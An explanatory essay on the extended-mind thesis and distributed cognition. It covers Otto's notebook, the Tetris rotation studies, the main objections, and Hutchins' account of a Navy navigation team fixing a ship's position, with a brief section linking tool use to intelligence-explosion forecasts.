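# Extended and distributed cognition as a model of minds upgraded by tools

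## What do extended mind, distributed cognition and improver mean?

The extended-mind thesis is the claim in philosophy of mind that things outside the body can be parts of a person's thinking and beliefs, not only causes of them. Distributed cognition is a branch of cognitive science that studies thinking as something done by a system of people, instruments and records. Both took their present form in the 1990s and start from ordinary cases in which people use things to help them think.

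Long multiplication on paper is such a case. To multiply 346 by 27, a person writes one number under the other with the units aligned. Seven sixes are 42, so the person writes 2 and carries 4, then multiplies the 4 and the 3 by 7 in the same way, adding the carried digits, to complete a first row of 2,422. The second row, for the 20, is 6,920, and the two rows add up to 9,342. The person multiplies only two single digits at a time, recalling each product from memory, finding the next pair of digits by eye, and writing each result by hand where a later step will need it. The paper holds the first row while the person works on the second, and the columns keep the tens apart from the hundreds. Many people who manage this easily would fail with their eyes shut, because they would have to remember 2,422 while working out 6,920.

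The unit of analysis is the system whose abilities someone is describing. It may be a brain, a person with a tool, or a team with its equipment. In the multiplication that gave 9,342, the brain supplied the single-digit products and decided where to look and write next, while the person with pencil and paper produced the final answer. A wider system would also include the teacher who taught the method and the people who worked out a notation with columns. In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) list pen-and-paper multiplication among cases where the brain performs some of the operations and the person hands others over to outside materials.

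The choice of unit matters because one unit may have an ability that another lacks. Effects with a tool are changes in performance that last only while the tool is in use, such as being able to multiply long numbers on paper. Effects of a tool are changes in the person that remain when the tool is gone. These lasting effects can be gains or losses. A pupil who has filled many pages with sums may learn to picture the columns and do short sums without writing, while a pupil who always reaches for a calculator may forget the multiplication table.

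The sheet of figures is a cognitive artifact, a made object that stores, shows or transforms information for someone doing a mental task. Maps, shopping lists and slide rules are others. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the psychologist Donald Norman introduced the term in the 1990s for devices designed to handle information in these ways. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins preferred a looser usage because people also think with things nobody made, such as the night sky, which Micronesian navigators can see as a compass with 32 points. The sky is not a cognitive artifact under the definition used here, though it does much the same job as one.

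Writing down the carried 4 is an epistemic action, an act done to make a mental task easier. A builder who fills a hole in a dam with cement, by contrast, acts for the physical result. The term comes from David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who studied players of Tetris, a computer game in which falling shapes have to fit into gaps. Clark and Chalmers report from this study that turning a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not only to put it in position.

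### What makes something mental

Whether pencil marks or button presses could be part of someone's thinking depends on what makes a state mental. Functionalism is the view that a state is mental because of what it does, not because of what it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) uses the example of pain, a state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the state, and wincing. In humans, some kind of nerve activity may play that role. On this view, if a silicon state played it in a Martian, the Martian would be in pain too. Hilary Putnam developed an early modern version of functionalism in the 1960s, after Alan Turing's work on thinking machines had suggested that one program could run on many kinds of hardware.

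The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) applies the same reasoning to memory. If the essential function of memory is to store information for later use, then anything that has this function in a suitable system is a memory, much as anything that traps or kills mice is a mousetrap. This definition doesn't require memory to be inside the skull, and the philosopher Michael Wheeler defends a position called extended functionalism on this basis. But a functionalist can still deny that a sheet of paper does what human memory does, by describing the function of memory in enough detail. How detailed that description should be is one of the unresolved questions in the debate over extended minds.

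### Three claims about tools and thinking

Clark and Chalmers use the parity principle to argue from what a process does to where cognition can take place. Under this principle, a process in the world counts as cognitive if it would count as cognitive when done in the head. They compare three people who judge whether shapes fit into sockets. The first turns the shapes in imagination. The second can press a button that turns them on a screen. The third, in a science-fiction future, has a neural implant that turns them as fast as the computer does. Most people will grant that the implant takes part in thinking. The button has the same computational role and differs only in being outside the skin, so rejecting it for that reason alone assumes that cognition stops at the skin, which is the point in dispute.

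So far the argument concerns processing. Clark and Chalmers go a step further and argue that beliefs, too, can lie partly outside the body. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook. A reader can accept that the written columns are part of a calculation and still think that all beliefs are in the head. The full extended-mind thesis covers both processing and beliefs.

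Embedded cognition is the rival claim that thinking stays inside the organism but depends heavily on things outside it. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, gives the example of a man who wants to speak to his best friend, the only other living thing in the room. He could keep a detailed inner picture of the room and search it for a match with a stored image of her, but glancing round for signs of life takes much less effort. Facts about the room reduce the work his brain must do, and a psychologist who ignored the room would misdescribe what the brain is doing. On the embedded view, though, the thinking still happens inside the man's body.

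Extended and embedded cognition are easy to confuse because they agree about so much. Clark and Chalmers support their view by noting that performance at multiplication will fall without the paper, much as it would if part of the brain were removed, but a defender of embedded cognition expects the same drop. The two views differ over whether the paper is part of the process or something the process needs. Rupert objects to quickly inferring that something is part of a process because the process needs it. Nobody can fully understand the German invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, yet that economy was not part of the invasion. His comparison shows that dependence is not enough, but it does not answer the argument from parity, which rests on what the outside thing does. Rupert adds that if both views explain the findings equally well, he would keep the more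 conservative one, which leaves the familiar thinking subject in place.

Distributed cognition, unlike either of these claims, is a field of study. It treats thinking as something done by a whole system of people, instruments and records. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000), in *Distributed Cognition*, base it on two principles. First, the unit of analysis includes whatever elements work together in a process, wherever they are. Second, the researcher looks for a wider range of mechanisms than the handling of symbols inside one head. Remembering in an airline cockpit, for instance, involves what the pilots recall, what they do with objects, and what passes between them. They describe three ways a process can be distributed: across the members of a group, across inner and outer structure, and through time, so that the products of earlier work change the nature of later work. Long multiplication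 shows the last two. The pupil works with columns on paper, using a method other people developed long ago, which fits their description of culture as a process that "accumulates partial solutions to frequently encountered problems".

Hutchins (2013) later explained in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition* how distributed cognition differs from the extended-mind thesis. The extended-mind thesis holds that some thinking extends beyond the organism and some does not, and that it always extends from a centre, either a person or a brain. Distributed cognition assumes no centre. Some systems have several centres or none, and even a single brain is a distributed system in Hutchins's sense, because it is made up of very many interacting neurons. He concedes that no experiment could prove or disprove the perspective, because it is a choice about how to look at cognition and makes no empirical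 claim of its own. Particular hypotheses framed within it can be disproved, and he counts the hypothesis of extended cognition among them.

The concession limits what evidence from teams can establish. A study might show in detail how a crew and its instruments work out an answer that no member could have worked out alone. Someone who believes in embedded cognition can accept all of it, because a description of how a team computes does not by itself show that a chart is part of anyone's mind. Rupert sets group cases aside. He allows that groups may act as computational systems of a sort, but doubts that anyone clearly understands whether groups have mental states.

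### Where the two research programmes came from

Distributed cognition grew out of work at sea. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) recounts that in November 1980 he was aboard a US Navy ship to study what the operators of its steam plant knew. As the ship approached Seattle, he went up to the navigation bridge and recorded the orders sent to the engine room, but the navigation team held his attention.

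Hutchins returned to the subject in the summer of 1984, as a civilian scientist at a Navy personnel laboratory in San Diego, where he was free to choose his own project. He meant to study how individuals think outside the laboratory, and concluded that the thinking was spread over the group only after a first period of observation at sea. The book that followed extends the unit of analysis beyond the individual and treats a ship's navigation team as a computing system. Hutchins uses "computation" to mean passing representational states from one medium to another. A representational state is a piece of information in a particular form, such as a spoken bearing or a pencil line on a chart. In the multiplication above, the carried 4 is first a thought and then a mark, and the same description covers both. He can therefore describe people and equipment in one vocabulary without taking a position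 on what kind of computation goes on inside a head.

Clark and Chalmers published their article in *Analysis* three years after that book, drawing on both the book and the Tetris study. Putnam and Tyler Burge had already argued for externalism, the doctrine that the content of a thought about water depends partly on what the stuff in the thinker's surroundings has been. Such outside factors may lie far back in the thinker's history and have no effect at the moment of thinking. Clark and Chalmers called their own position active externalism because the outside things in their cases affect what happens next. For example, if a digit in the first row of the sum is changed, the person will write a different answer.

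### Improvers and upgraded improvers

An improver is a system that makes tools, methods or other systems work better, which is different from using a tool well. In November 2008, at the start of his debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson observed that some companies make or service tools while others specialise in redesigning and inventing them. A firm that finds a better scale for a slide rule is an improver, while one that keeps making the same slide rule is a toolmaker. An improver can also be a person, a laboratory or a machine. In *Things that make us smart*, Norman writes that "the power of the unaided mind is highly overrated" and says the mind's real powers come from devising outside aids, which is an improver's work.

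An upgraded improver is an improver whose capacity to make further improvements has increased. Suppose an engineer who designs calculating instruments learns long multiplication. She may have been upgraded if she can now work out designs that were previously too hard for her and her instruments get better as a result, though deciding this requires a stricter test than her speed at sums. If she only gets through her household accounts faster, she has not been upgraded as an improver. Much depends on the rate-limiting step, the part of a process whose speed limits the speed of the whole. If each new instrument needs a month of trials and the arithmetic used to take a day, doing the arithmetic in an hour changes very little.

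Forecasts of fast progress in artificial intelligence raise the question of whether people with tools are upgraded improvers. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, forecasts that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of progress into years or months. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the issue as one of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more a mind improves when it puts its gains back into improving minds. One argument he sets out for an explosion is that farming, science and computers all paid off without letting anyone enlarge their brain or speed up their neurons,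 whereas an AI could use its gains to improve its own hardware and algorithms. He also states an opposing view, which he tentatively attributes to Hanson, that a world full of clever people reinvesting their discoveries has grown roughly exponentially, and that switching from carbon to silicon gives no reason to expect anything else. The argument about farming, science and computers takes the brain as its unit of analysis. Clark and Chalmers suggest that the "intellectual explosion" of recent human evolution may owe as much to language, which let people extend their thinking into the world, as to any change inside the head. If they are right, and the unit is the person together with words, paper and instruments, then people may have been upgrading the improver for a very long time, and the pace of past progress is evidence of what such upgrades bring.

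## Can a notebook be part of someone's mind?

Clark and Chalmers argue that paper and instruments can be part of a thinker, and not just things a thinker uses. They first use the game of Tetris to argue that some mental processing happens outside the head, then use the example of a man with a notebook to argue that some beliefs are outside it too.

### Turning shapes on a screen

The Tetris argument compares rotating a shape in imagination, with a button, and with a neural implant. Its timings come from *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, where Kirsh and Maglio (1994) estimate that rotating a shape in the head takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds, while choosing the button and rotating the shape on the screen takes about 300.

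The figure for mental turning is rough. It comes from a pilot test in which three players looked at two shapes side by side and pressed one of two buttons to report whether they matched or were mirror images. Those reaction times presumably include seeing the shapes and pressing the button as well as the turning. Still, the gap between mental turning and turning by button is large enough to remain even if the figure is off by a good deal. Keystrokes in the game were around 250 milliseconds apart on average. Even if turning a shape by button took that long, plus 200 milliseconds to choose the button, it would be faster than the lower estimate for turning it mentally.

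How often players press the button, and when, is stronger evidence that they think with it. A shape with four orientations appears in a random one and may have to finish in any of them, so a player who turned shapes only to position them would make 1.5 turns on average, but players made more. Kirsh and Maglio doubt that the extra turns are false starts by people who haven't yet decided where to put the shape, because a player who overshoots needs up to three more turns to recover, and experts make extra turns too.

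Players sometimes turned a shape less than 100 milliseconds after it began to appear, when most of it was still hidden above the top of the screen. Turning it then exposes the hidden part 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner than waiting does. Players turned a half-hidden shape most often when they couldn't identify it from the visible part or the column it was falling in. They were evidently sensitive to the column, though none of those interviewed reported noticing that different shapes start in different columns.

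A believer in embedded cognition can accept all of this as a discovery about how players save their brains some work. Clark and Chalmers use the parity principle to go further, arguing that if turning a shape with the implant is thinking, so is turning it with the button. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later defence of the thesis, Clark adds a Martian born with the same equipment for turning shapes quickly. He argues that nobody would hesitate to call the Martian's use of it mental rotation, and that the button sets off the same computation.

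*There is no Argument that the Mind Extends*, a critical paper on the thesis, points out a weakness in the comparison. Someone who turns a shape in imagination is conscious of the image, whereas a screen only causes a conscious experience in the person looking at it. A games console would not be thinking just because it was running inside a skull. The paper repairs the example by imagining a display deep in the visual system that, like the screen, only causes the player's experience. But anyone who doubts that the button is part of thought can also doubt that the display is. Akagi (2009), who defends extended cognition, also considers the implant a controversial case, since a stone inside someone's head would not be thinking. Defenders of the Tetris argument therefore need to explain why the implant counts as part of thought, which the timings cannot do.

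### Inga, Otto and Twin Otto

The argument about beliefs begins with Inga, who hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She thinks for a moment, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Most people would say she believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Philosophers call this a standing or dispositional belief, as opposed to an occurrent belief, which a person is consciously considering at the time.

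Otto relies on a notebook because he has Alzheimer's disease. He carries it everywhere and writes down what he learns. He too hears about the exhibition, finds "53rd Street" in the notebook, and walks there. Clark and Chalmers argue that Inga's stored information is a belief because it is there when she needs it and, together with her wish to see the exhibition, explains where she goes. Otto's entry does the same for him. They conclude that even before he looked, Otto also believed the museum was on 53rd Street, and that this belief was partly in the notebook.

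Clark and Chalmers illustrate the conclusion with Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards. Some time ago, Twin Otto mistakenly wrote "51st Street" in his notebook, so he walks to 51st Street. Since nothing inside the two men differs, Clark and Chalmers conclude that the difference in belief lies in the notebooks.

The most common reply, according to Clark, is still that Otto at first believes only that the address is in the notebook, and comes to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street when he reads it. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step". He answers that Inga could be described the same way: she believes that her memory holds the address, consults it, and then believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. Nobody describes Inga that way, because she uses her memory without forming beliefs about it, and Otto is so used to his notebook that he uses it the same way.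 But this is true of Otto only by stipulation, and whether real people use notebooks so unthinkingly is an empirical question.

Otto also has to look at something, while Inga does not. Clark and Chalmers answer that this begs the question, because calling Otto's looking perception assumes that the notebook is outside the system. If Otto and the notebook form one system, information passing from page to brain is moving within it. They concede that looking something up feels different from remembering it, but they doubt that the feeling matters. The Terminator sees his memories displayed across his field of vision, and they are presumably still memories. The philosopher Martin Davies suggested another sign that the notebook is a perceived object, which is that Otto could misread it. Clark replies that Inga can also make a mistake when retrieving a sound memory.

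### Portability and the four conditions

One objection is that real thinking has to be portable. On this view, the mind is the set of abilities a person can bring to any task anywhere, and a calculator is an extra because its owner can leave it at home. Clark and Chalmers see some merit in this and agree that the brain's portable resources are of interest in their own right. But people count on their fingers, which are portable and outside the brain, and engineers used to carry slide rules on their belts. If everybody always carried a calculator, portability would no longer exclude it. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the objection really calls for reliable coupling, meaning that the resource is available when the person needs it. Brains don't meet a stricter standard, since sleep and drink temporarily disable them.

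Not everything within reach is part of a mind, however, so they list the features that make Otto's case a clear one:

1. The notebook is a constant in Otto's life, and he rarely acts without consulting it where it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
3. On retrieving the information he automatically endorses it.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

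Clark and Chalmers call the fourth feature, past conscious endorsement, arguable because people may be able to acquire beliefs they never endorsed, through subliminal perception or memory tampering. Clark lists only the other three features in *Memento's Revenge*. Without the fourth, Otto seems to believe a false address that a prankster has added to his notebook, even before he reads it, provided the handwriting is a good imitation of his own and he would trust the entry as he trusts the rest.

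Clark judges that a book in his home library fails the test and the implant passes. Mobile access to Google also fails, because people do not automatically accept what they find there (AI assistants raise the same issue of trust). Other people rarely pass. As an exception, Clark and Chalmers cite a newspaper account of the basketball coach John Wooden, who seldom remembered names and relied on his wife's excellent memory for them to recognise people in crowded hotel lobbies.

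The philosopher Kim Sterelny objects to the trust condition. Signals inside the body pass between parts that evolved to cooperate, while a notebook lies in a public space where other people can deceive and sabotage. People check information from that space, so, he argues, it never becomes part of one cognitive system with the brain. Clark accepts the observation and argues that the less someone guards against deception in using a source, the closer the source comes to working like an inner one. On this view, if Otto began to suspect tampering and check his entries, the notebook would stop being part of his mind, even if his suspicion was groundless. This is consistent, but it makes the boundary of a mind depend on confidence rather than accuracy, so a man who carelessly trusts a notebook full of errors can have a more extended mind than a man who carefully checks a good one.

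### Coupling and constitution

Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, concede that thinking could extend beyond the body without breaking any law of logic or nature, but they deny that anyone has made a case that it does. Their later essay, *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, opens with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of a coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to conclude that a thing is part of a thinker's mind because it interacts closely with the thinker. The nerve cells that lead to a muscle, for example, interact closely with it but are not part of it.

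Clark responds in *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind* with his own joke about a nerve cell in a monkey's visual system. He argues that a pencil or notebook, like the cell, can be part of a thinking system without itself thinking, provided it is coupled to the system in the right way. The conditions of availability and trust are meant to specify what the right way is. The case of the nerve and the muscle then looks less damaging, because both belong to the larger system that moves the limb. But the reply does not explain why being available and trusted should be enough to make something part of a mind, which was the main objection.

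Adams and Aizawa say that a "mark of the cognitive" is missing, meaning an account of what separates cognitive processes from all others. They propose two conditions. First, cognitive processes involve non-derived content, meaning at least some of their states stand for things without depending on anyone's convention. Second, they are causal processes of particular kinds, which psychologists can describe by laws. Words on a page stand for things only by convention, so a notebook on its own fails the first condition.

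Clark points out that people also reason with conventional symbols in their heads. Someone may solve a problem by picturing two overlapping circles, and the overlap stands for shared members only because logicians adopted that usage. Adams and Aizawa think this confuses how a drawing gets its meaning with how a mental image does. Without cars there would be no mental images of cars, but nobody concludes that such an image gets its meaning by convention. Clark's better example is Martians who store exact pictures of pages they have seen and read the pictures later. The pictures contain only conventional writing, but it would be odd to deny that they are part of the Martians' memory.

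Adams and Aizawa hold that a process with no intrinsic content is not cognitive. Clark can agree, because many of Otto's brain states have such content when he reads his notebook. They still disagree about whether the writing itself must have intrinsic content when nobody is reading it. Clark sees no reason why it should. If moral agents must be able to reason about the good of others, it does not follow that each part of a moral agent must be able to do so.

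The two sides disagree about whether one science could cover the causal processes in both brains and tools. A Tetris screen rotates a shape by firing electrons at a cathode-ray tube, which is nothing like what a brain does. People also use tattoos, photo albums and card indexes as memory aids, and Adams and Aizawa see hardly any chance of finding laws that hold for all of these and for brains. Clark suspects that the processes inside the head are just as varied. For example, conscious seeing and the use of vision to guide fine movements may depend on quite different kinds of computation. Adams and Aizawa accept that brain processes vary, but they think the brain has a limited set of mechanisms, whereas people can make tools out of anything and on any principle. That distinction seems fair, but they also admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive.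 This weakens their argument, because without such a theory it is hard to say how much variety is too much.

### How remembering differs from looking things up

Rupert disputes the likeness between Inga and Otto. He argues that the external parts of a supposed extended memory differ so much from memories in the head that they belong to a different kind, so we should not argue from the resemblance. For example, people who try to recall a list tend to do best with the first and last items, while the middle entries in a notebook are as legible as the rest. People also remember more when they can group items into chunks.

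Human recall is also partly reconstruction, influenced by the person's mood, goals and what they have learned since. A questioner can lead a witness to misremember the colour of a car in an accident, but a note the witness made at the scene won't change. Philosophers still raise this objection. In *The Write Kind of Memory*, a paper in an undergraduate philosophy journal, Popple (2026) accepts that causal role determines what is cognitive, but argues that Otto's notebook doesn't have the same role as Inga's memory because memory is reconstructive.

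Clark accepts the facts about memory, but claims that once Otto retrieves a notebook entry, it guides his reasoning and behaviour as a remembered fact would. The witness with a note and the one with a false memory may give different answers about the car, but each acts on the answer in the same way. Clark adds that for many years researchers widely thought of the mind as working with fixed text and rules, and nobody concluded from this that people could not think. So a passive store is not necessarily outside the mind.

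The historical point is good, but it does not quite answer Rupert's. Rupert is asking what psychologists should group together to discover how memory works, while Clark is asking when it is right to say that somebody believes something. A notebook entry could count as a belief when we explain why Otto walked to 53rd Street and still be of no use to a researcher who studies forgetting.

Rupert prefers embedded cognition because it is the more conservative theory, but Clark and Chalmers claim that their view is simpler. The embedded account explains Otto's walk by his wish to see the museum, his belief that the address is in the notebook, and the fact that the notebook has 53rd Street in it. Clark and Chalmers need only the wish and a belief that the museum is on 53rd Street, and their explanations of everything else Otto does are shorter in the same way. Embedded cognition keeps the theory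 simpler, while their view simplifies each explanation. However, the shorter explanation leaves out the notebook, so it does not show why Otto cannot find the museum on a dark night when he has no light to read by. An account that mentions the notebook predicts this.

### Does functionalism let in too much?

The philosopher Mark Sprevak grants that functionalism leads to extended cognition, but he counts this against functionalism. According to Akagi, Sprevak's argument depends on how finely a functionalist describes what mental states do. A fine description can separate brains from notebooks and computers, but it also excludes imaginable Martians who think well with different equipment. A coarse description includes the Martians, but also Otto's notebook. Sprevak thinks it would also imply, ridiculously in his view, that anyone standing in a library believes its contents and that anyone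 who owns a graphing calculator knows integral calculus.

The four conditions would rule out the library, since visitors have not read most of the books, let alone endorsed them. But Akagi calls the conditions obviously ad hoc as Clark and Chalmers present them, and a functionalist may not be entitled to them. Many memories are hard to retrieve, and some come to mind too rarely to count as constants in a person's life. If such memories are still beliefs, the conditions set a stricter standard for notebooks than for brains, which the parity principle was meant to forbid.

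Terry Dartnall put a related case to Clark. Suppose someone has a chip in their head that holds a treatise on nuclear physics, perhaps in a language they cannot read. That person does not know nuclear physics. Clark compares the chip to learning a Latin text by rote without understanding it. Most people would accept that this gives some kind of knowledge, but it is knowledge of the words. With this comparison Clark can still defend the case of Otto, who understands what he has written, but he has to admit that storage and access don't amount to knowing a subject.

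Clark says that he and Chalmers favour a rather coarse description. The person must typically trust the information, and it must guide their choices and reasoning in roughly the usual ways, so that they could live among other people without constant misunderstandings. Clark doesn't see how to make these requirements stricter without treating human beings as the standard for all minds. He also concedes that information kept in public space probably never works exactly like information kept in the brain.

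Akagi responds differently. He accuses Sprevak of confusing the claim about processing with the claim about beliefs, and he defends a modest version of the processing claim, in which the roles that matter are computational. The library and calculator examples cause trouble because of what they imply about what people believe and know, and a claim about computation need not have those implications. This gives some protection to the claim that processing extends to the Tetris button and sums on paper, but not to the claim that Otto's notebook holds his belief about the museum.

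### A parity principle in reverse

*There is no Argument that the Mind Extends* charges Clark and Chalmers with begging the question, and reverses their principle. Under the reversed principle, if part of the head functions as a process that people would without hesitation call non-mental if it happened outside the head, then that part of the head is not mental either. Most people would say that an unread entry in a notebook is not a mental state. By the reversed principle, Inga's unconsulted memory of the address is not one either, and only what she is conscious of at the moment belongs to her mind.

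Both principles set aside the boundary of the skull, and both have surprising results. On the common-sense view, Inga's stored memory is mental and Otto's notebook is not. Accepting the original principle means giving up the judgement about Otto, while accepting the reversed one means giving up the judgement about Inga. People will choose between the principles according to what they already think about whether minds extend, so neither principle can settle that question.

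Clark and Chalmers anticipated this reply, remarking that counting only occurrent beliefs would be extreme but "may be the most consistent way to deny Otto's belief". Clark objects that this view reduces a person to a series of passing thoughts, cut off from the knowledge and memories that guide their actions. His objection is a reason to keep counting Inga's standing belief, but not by itself a reason to count Otto's.

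The charge seems to show that the parity principle is not a neutral test. But anyone who counts Inga's memory as part of her mind, and denies that Otto's notebook is part of his, still has to name a difference between the two other than location. Adams and Aizawa point to non-derived content, and Rupert points to facts about memory. Keith Butler proposed that the brain, unlike the notebook, makes the final decision about what a person does. Clark answers that long-term memory does not make the final decision either, so if only the ultimate decision-maker counts, the mind might be no bigger than the frontal lobes.

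### Tools that complement the brain

John Sutton and Richard Menary developed a later version of the thesis, in which outside things can be part of thinking because they complement the brain, doing what it does badly or cannot do at all. Otto's notebook therefore does not need to resemble Inga's memory. Sutton is among the theorists who treat remembering as a process that can spread across the brain, the body and the world, and these parts need not work alike.

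Clark and Chalmers had already said something similar in passing. Children learn to think with words, and trainees in many professions learn with instruments, so their brains develop in ways that complement those words and instruments. They compare this to the way fish swim. Eddies in the water are nothing like fins, but fish are remarkably efficient swimmers partly because they exploit them, including the ones they create by flicking their tails.

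On this view, we should expect the differences that Rupert lists. A notebook is worth carrying because its entries do not merge with one another or change with the owner's mood. The Tetris findings also fit this version better than the original. A player who presses the button to rotate a shape that is still half hidden learns what the rest of it looks like, which mental rotation could not reveal. It is therefore hard to describe the button as a substitute for mental rotation in such cases.

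However, defenders of embedded cognition also believe that tools complement brains. Sterelny holds that the use of tools for thinking and the growth of richer mental representation drove each other in human evolution, but he still draws a firm line between the organism and its tools. He even thinks that such tools increase the load on the brain. Despite its faults, the parity principle gave a reason to count the notebook as part of the mind. Without the appeal to resemblance, defenders of extended cognition need another reason to count a complement as part of the mind rather than a very good aid, and they again face Adams and Aizawa's complaint about coupling.

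### What the dispute decides

Vold (2017), in *Location, location, location*, argues that the extended-mind thesis is about where mental states are, not what they are made of. She uses this distinction to free the thesis from functionalism and most of the standard objections, but the distinction also shows how narrow the disagreement is. Defenders of embedded cognition have no reason to deny that Otto finds the museum, or that he would be lost without his notebook. *There is no Argument that the Mind Extends* grants that he can find it with the notebook as well as he could from memory, and about as easily.

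If the notebook is part of Otto, a thief who takes it may be doing something closer to injuring him than to stealing his property. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally significant as interfering with the person. They also expect researchers to study external processes with methods once reserved for internal ones, although researchers could do this without deciding whose mind the processes belong to.

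Otto's ability to find places with his notebook does not depend on whether the notebook is part of his mind. Anyone can test that ability by sending him to a series of addresses with the notebook and then without it, and philosophers on both sides would have to accept the results. Suppose a friend notices that Twin Otto's notebook puts the museum on the wrong street, tells him, and changes "51st" to "53rd" while he watches. Clark and Chalmers would say that the friend has changed one of Twin Otto's standing beliefs by changing the page, and a defender of embedded cognition would say that the friend has changed what he will read the next time he looks, but both would expect him to reach the museum on his next trip.

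## How does a ship's navigation team work out its position?

The crew of a large ship entering harbour has to find the ship's position repeatedly while it moves, and several people with several instruments share the work. Hutchins studied this aboard a US Navy helicopter carrier that he calls the *Palau*. His account is the classic case in distributed cognition. Unlike the case of Otto and his notebook, it raises the question of whether a group of people and instruments can think.

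For most of a voyage, one person navigates alone. Near land, a team takes over because the work can be too much for any individual, as Seifert and Hutchins explain in *Learning from Error*, a study of navigation teams on several ships. Keller and Bazerman (1996) write in *Review Symposium*, a set of reviews of Hutchins's book, that the team on the ship *Palau* has up to ten people. The team usually takes a fix every three minutes, establishing the ship's position on the chart.

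### From telescope to pencil line

Suppose the ship is heading north up a channel at 10 knots, with three landmarks about 2,000 yards away. A lighthouse lies due west, a water tower roughly north-north-east, and the end of a pier roughly south-south-east. An observer stands on each side of the ship with an alidade, a telescopic sight mounted over a compass scale. The observers use these to measure each landmark's bearing, which is its direction in degrees clockwise from north. When the signal comes over the intercom, the observer on the left lines up the hairline in his sight with the lighthouse and reads 270. The observer on the right reads 030 for the water tower, then turns his sight to the pier and reads 150.

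Each observer speaks his digits into a telephone circuit. On the bridge, the recorder writes 270, 030 and 150 in a log and repeats them aloud to the plotter, who stands beside him at the chart. The plotter uses a kind of protractor called a hoey. *Hoey Position Plotter* describes it as a half-disc of celluloid with a jointed arm, marked so that the user can set the arm to any bearing without doing arithmetic. For the water tower, the plotter sets the arm to 030, aligns the disc with the north–south lines on the chart, slides it until the edge of the arm passes through the tower's symbol, and draws a line back towards the channel. The ship must be somewhere on that line, because the tower would have a different bearing from anywhere else on the water. The plotter does the same for the other two bearings, drawing a line east from the lighthouse for 270 and one north-north-west from the pier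 for 150.

The three lines almost meet at a point, leaving a small triangle, and the plotter takes the ship to be inside it. Some gap is normal. At 2,000 yards, a one-degree error moves a line sideways by about 35 yards. The observer on the right also cannot read two landmarks at once, and the ship moves five or six yards every second between readings. Meanwhile, other team members measure the depth of the water and take readings from radar and other devices to compare with the fix.

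In a post called *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a contributor to a seafarers' forum says he saw it done this way on US Navy ships from 1972 to 1987. He adds that a second team plotted the position by radar at the same time, for comparison and in case visibility suddenly got worse.

### A calculation that nobody does alone

Hutchins holds that the team is computing because it passes a representational state from one medium to another. The direction of the water tower starts as a fact about the harbour, then becomes a hairline against a scale, three spoken digits, three written digits, three spoken digits again, the angle of a celluloid arm, and a pencil line. Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, quotes Hutchins's remark that "each transformation is a trivial task for the person who performs it". Done in the right order, these tasks together establish the ship's position.

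The team finds the ship's position largely by changing the form of the bearings. Digits are easy to send by telephone, but nobody can see from "270, 030, 150" where the ship is. When the bearings are drawn as lines on a chart, the point where they cross shows the position without any trigonometry. Much of the calculation was also done before the ship sailed. Surveyors had fixed the position of the tower, and the designer of the hoey had worked out its markings. Hutchins describes this as computing in advance, and he includes the tools for calculating as well as partial results.

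The observer on the left can see a lighthouse and has its bearing, 270, but has no chart. The recorder has three bearings but no lines. The plotter has the lines, but he relies on other people's sightings to draw them. Senior members of the team may understand every job, Keller and Bazerman note, yet no one is aware of everything going on at any one moment. The *Palau*'s team divides up a calculation that one person could do more slowly. *The American Practical Navigator*, a standard manual, points out that a civilian navigator often has to take the bearings and plot them himself. On the *Palau*, though, the plotter does know the ship's position by the end of each cycle.

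Traditional navigators in Micronesia find their way between islands without a chart, a log or a protractor. The navigator follows the direction of an island to one side of his route, using the stars as reference points. As the canoe travels, that direction shifts from one star to the next, and he uses the shift to judge how far along the route he is. The island may be below the horizon, and where there is no suitable island he may imagine one. Keller and Bazerman describe the Micronesian navigator as keeping a bodily sense of being on the water among islands, stars and birds, whereas a Western navigator looks down on a map of the sea.

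Hutchins compares the two traditions using a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated what a system computes from the representations and procedures it uses, and both of these from the physical parts that carry them out. Hutchins argues that both traditions compute the same thing. In each, the direction of a known place limits where the vessel can be, and a second limit determines its position. They differ in their representations and in what carries them, with pencil lines in one case and imagined islands in the other.

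Hutchins regards the build-up of structure in charts and instruments over centuries as itself a cognitive process. A plotter on a modern carrier may therefore get a precise fix while doing less in his head than a navigator in a canoe. Hutchins rejects the inference that the carrier's instruments are a sign of better minds, which people draw when they look for ability only inside heads.

### Why the team draws a third line

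Any two lines that are not parallel cross somewhere. Suppose the observer on the right misreads the water tower's bearing as 040. If the plotter used only the tower and the lighthouse, the two lines would cross about 450 yards west of the ship, and nothing on the chart would look wrong. The line from the pier passes through the ship's true position and misses that crossing, so the plotter gets a triangle with sides of roughly 370 to 450 yards instead of one a few dozen yards across.

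The triangle shows that there is an error but not which bearing caused it, since each corner is a valid crossing of two lines. The plotter has to ask for new readings or check other evidence, such as the depth of the water or the course since the last fix. He can also miss an error that affects all three bearings. If the ship and the landmarks happen to lie on one circle, a compass that is off by a few degrees will turn all three lines by the same angle, and they will still meet at a point, but in the wrong place.

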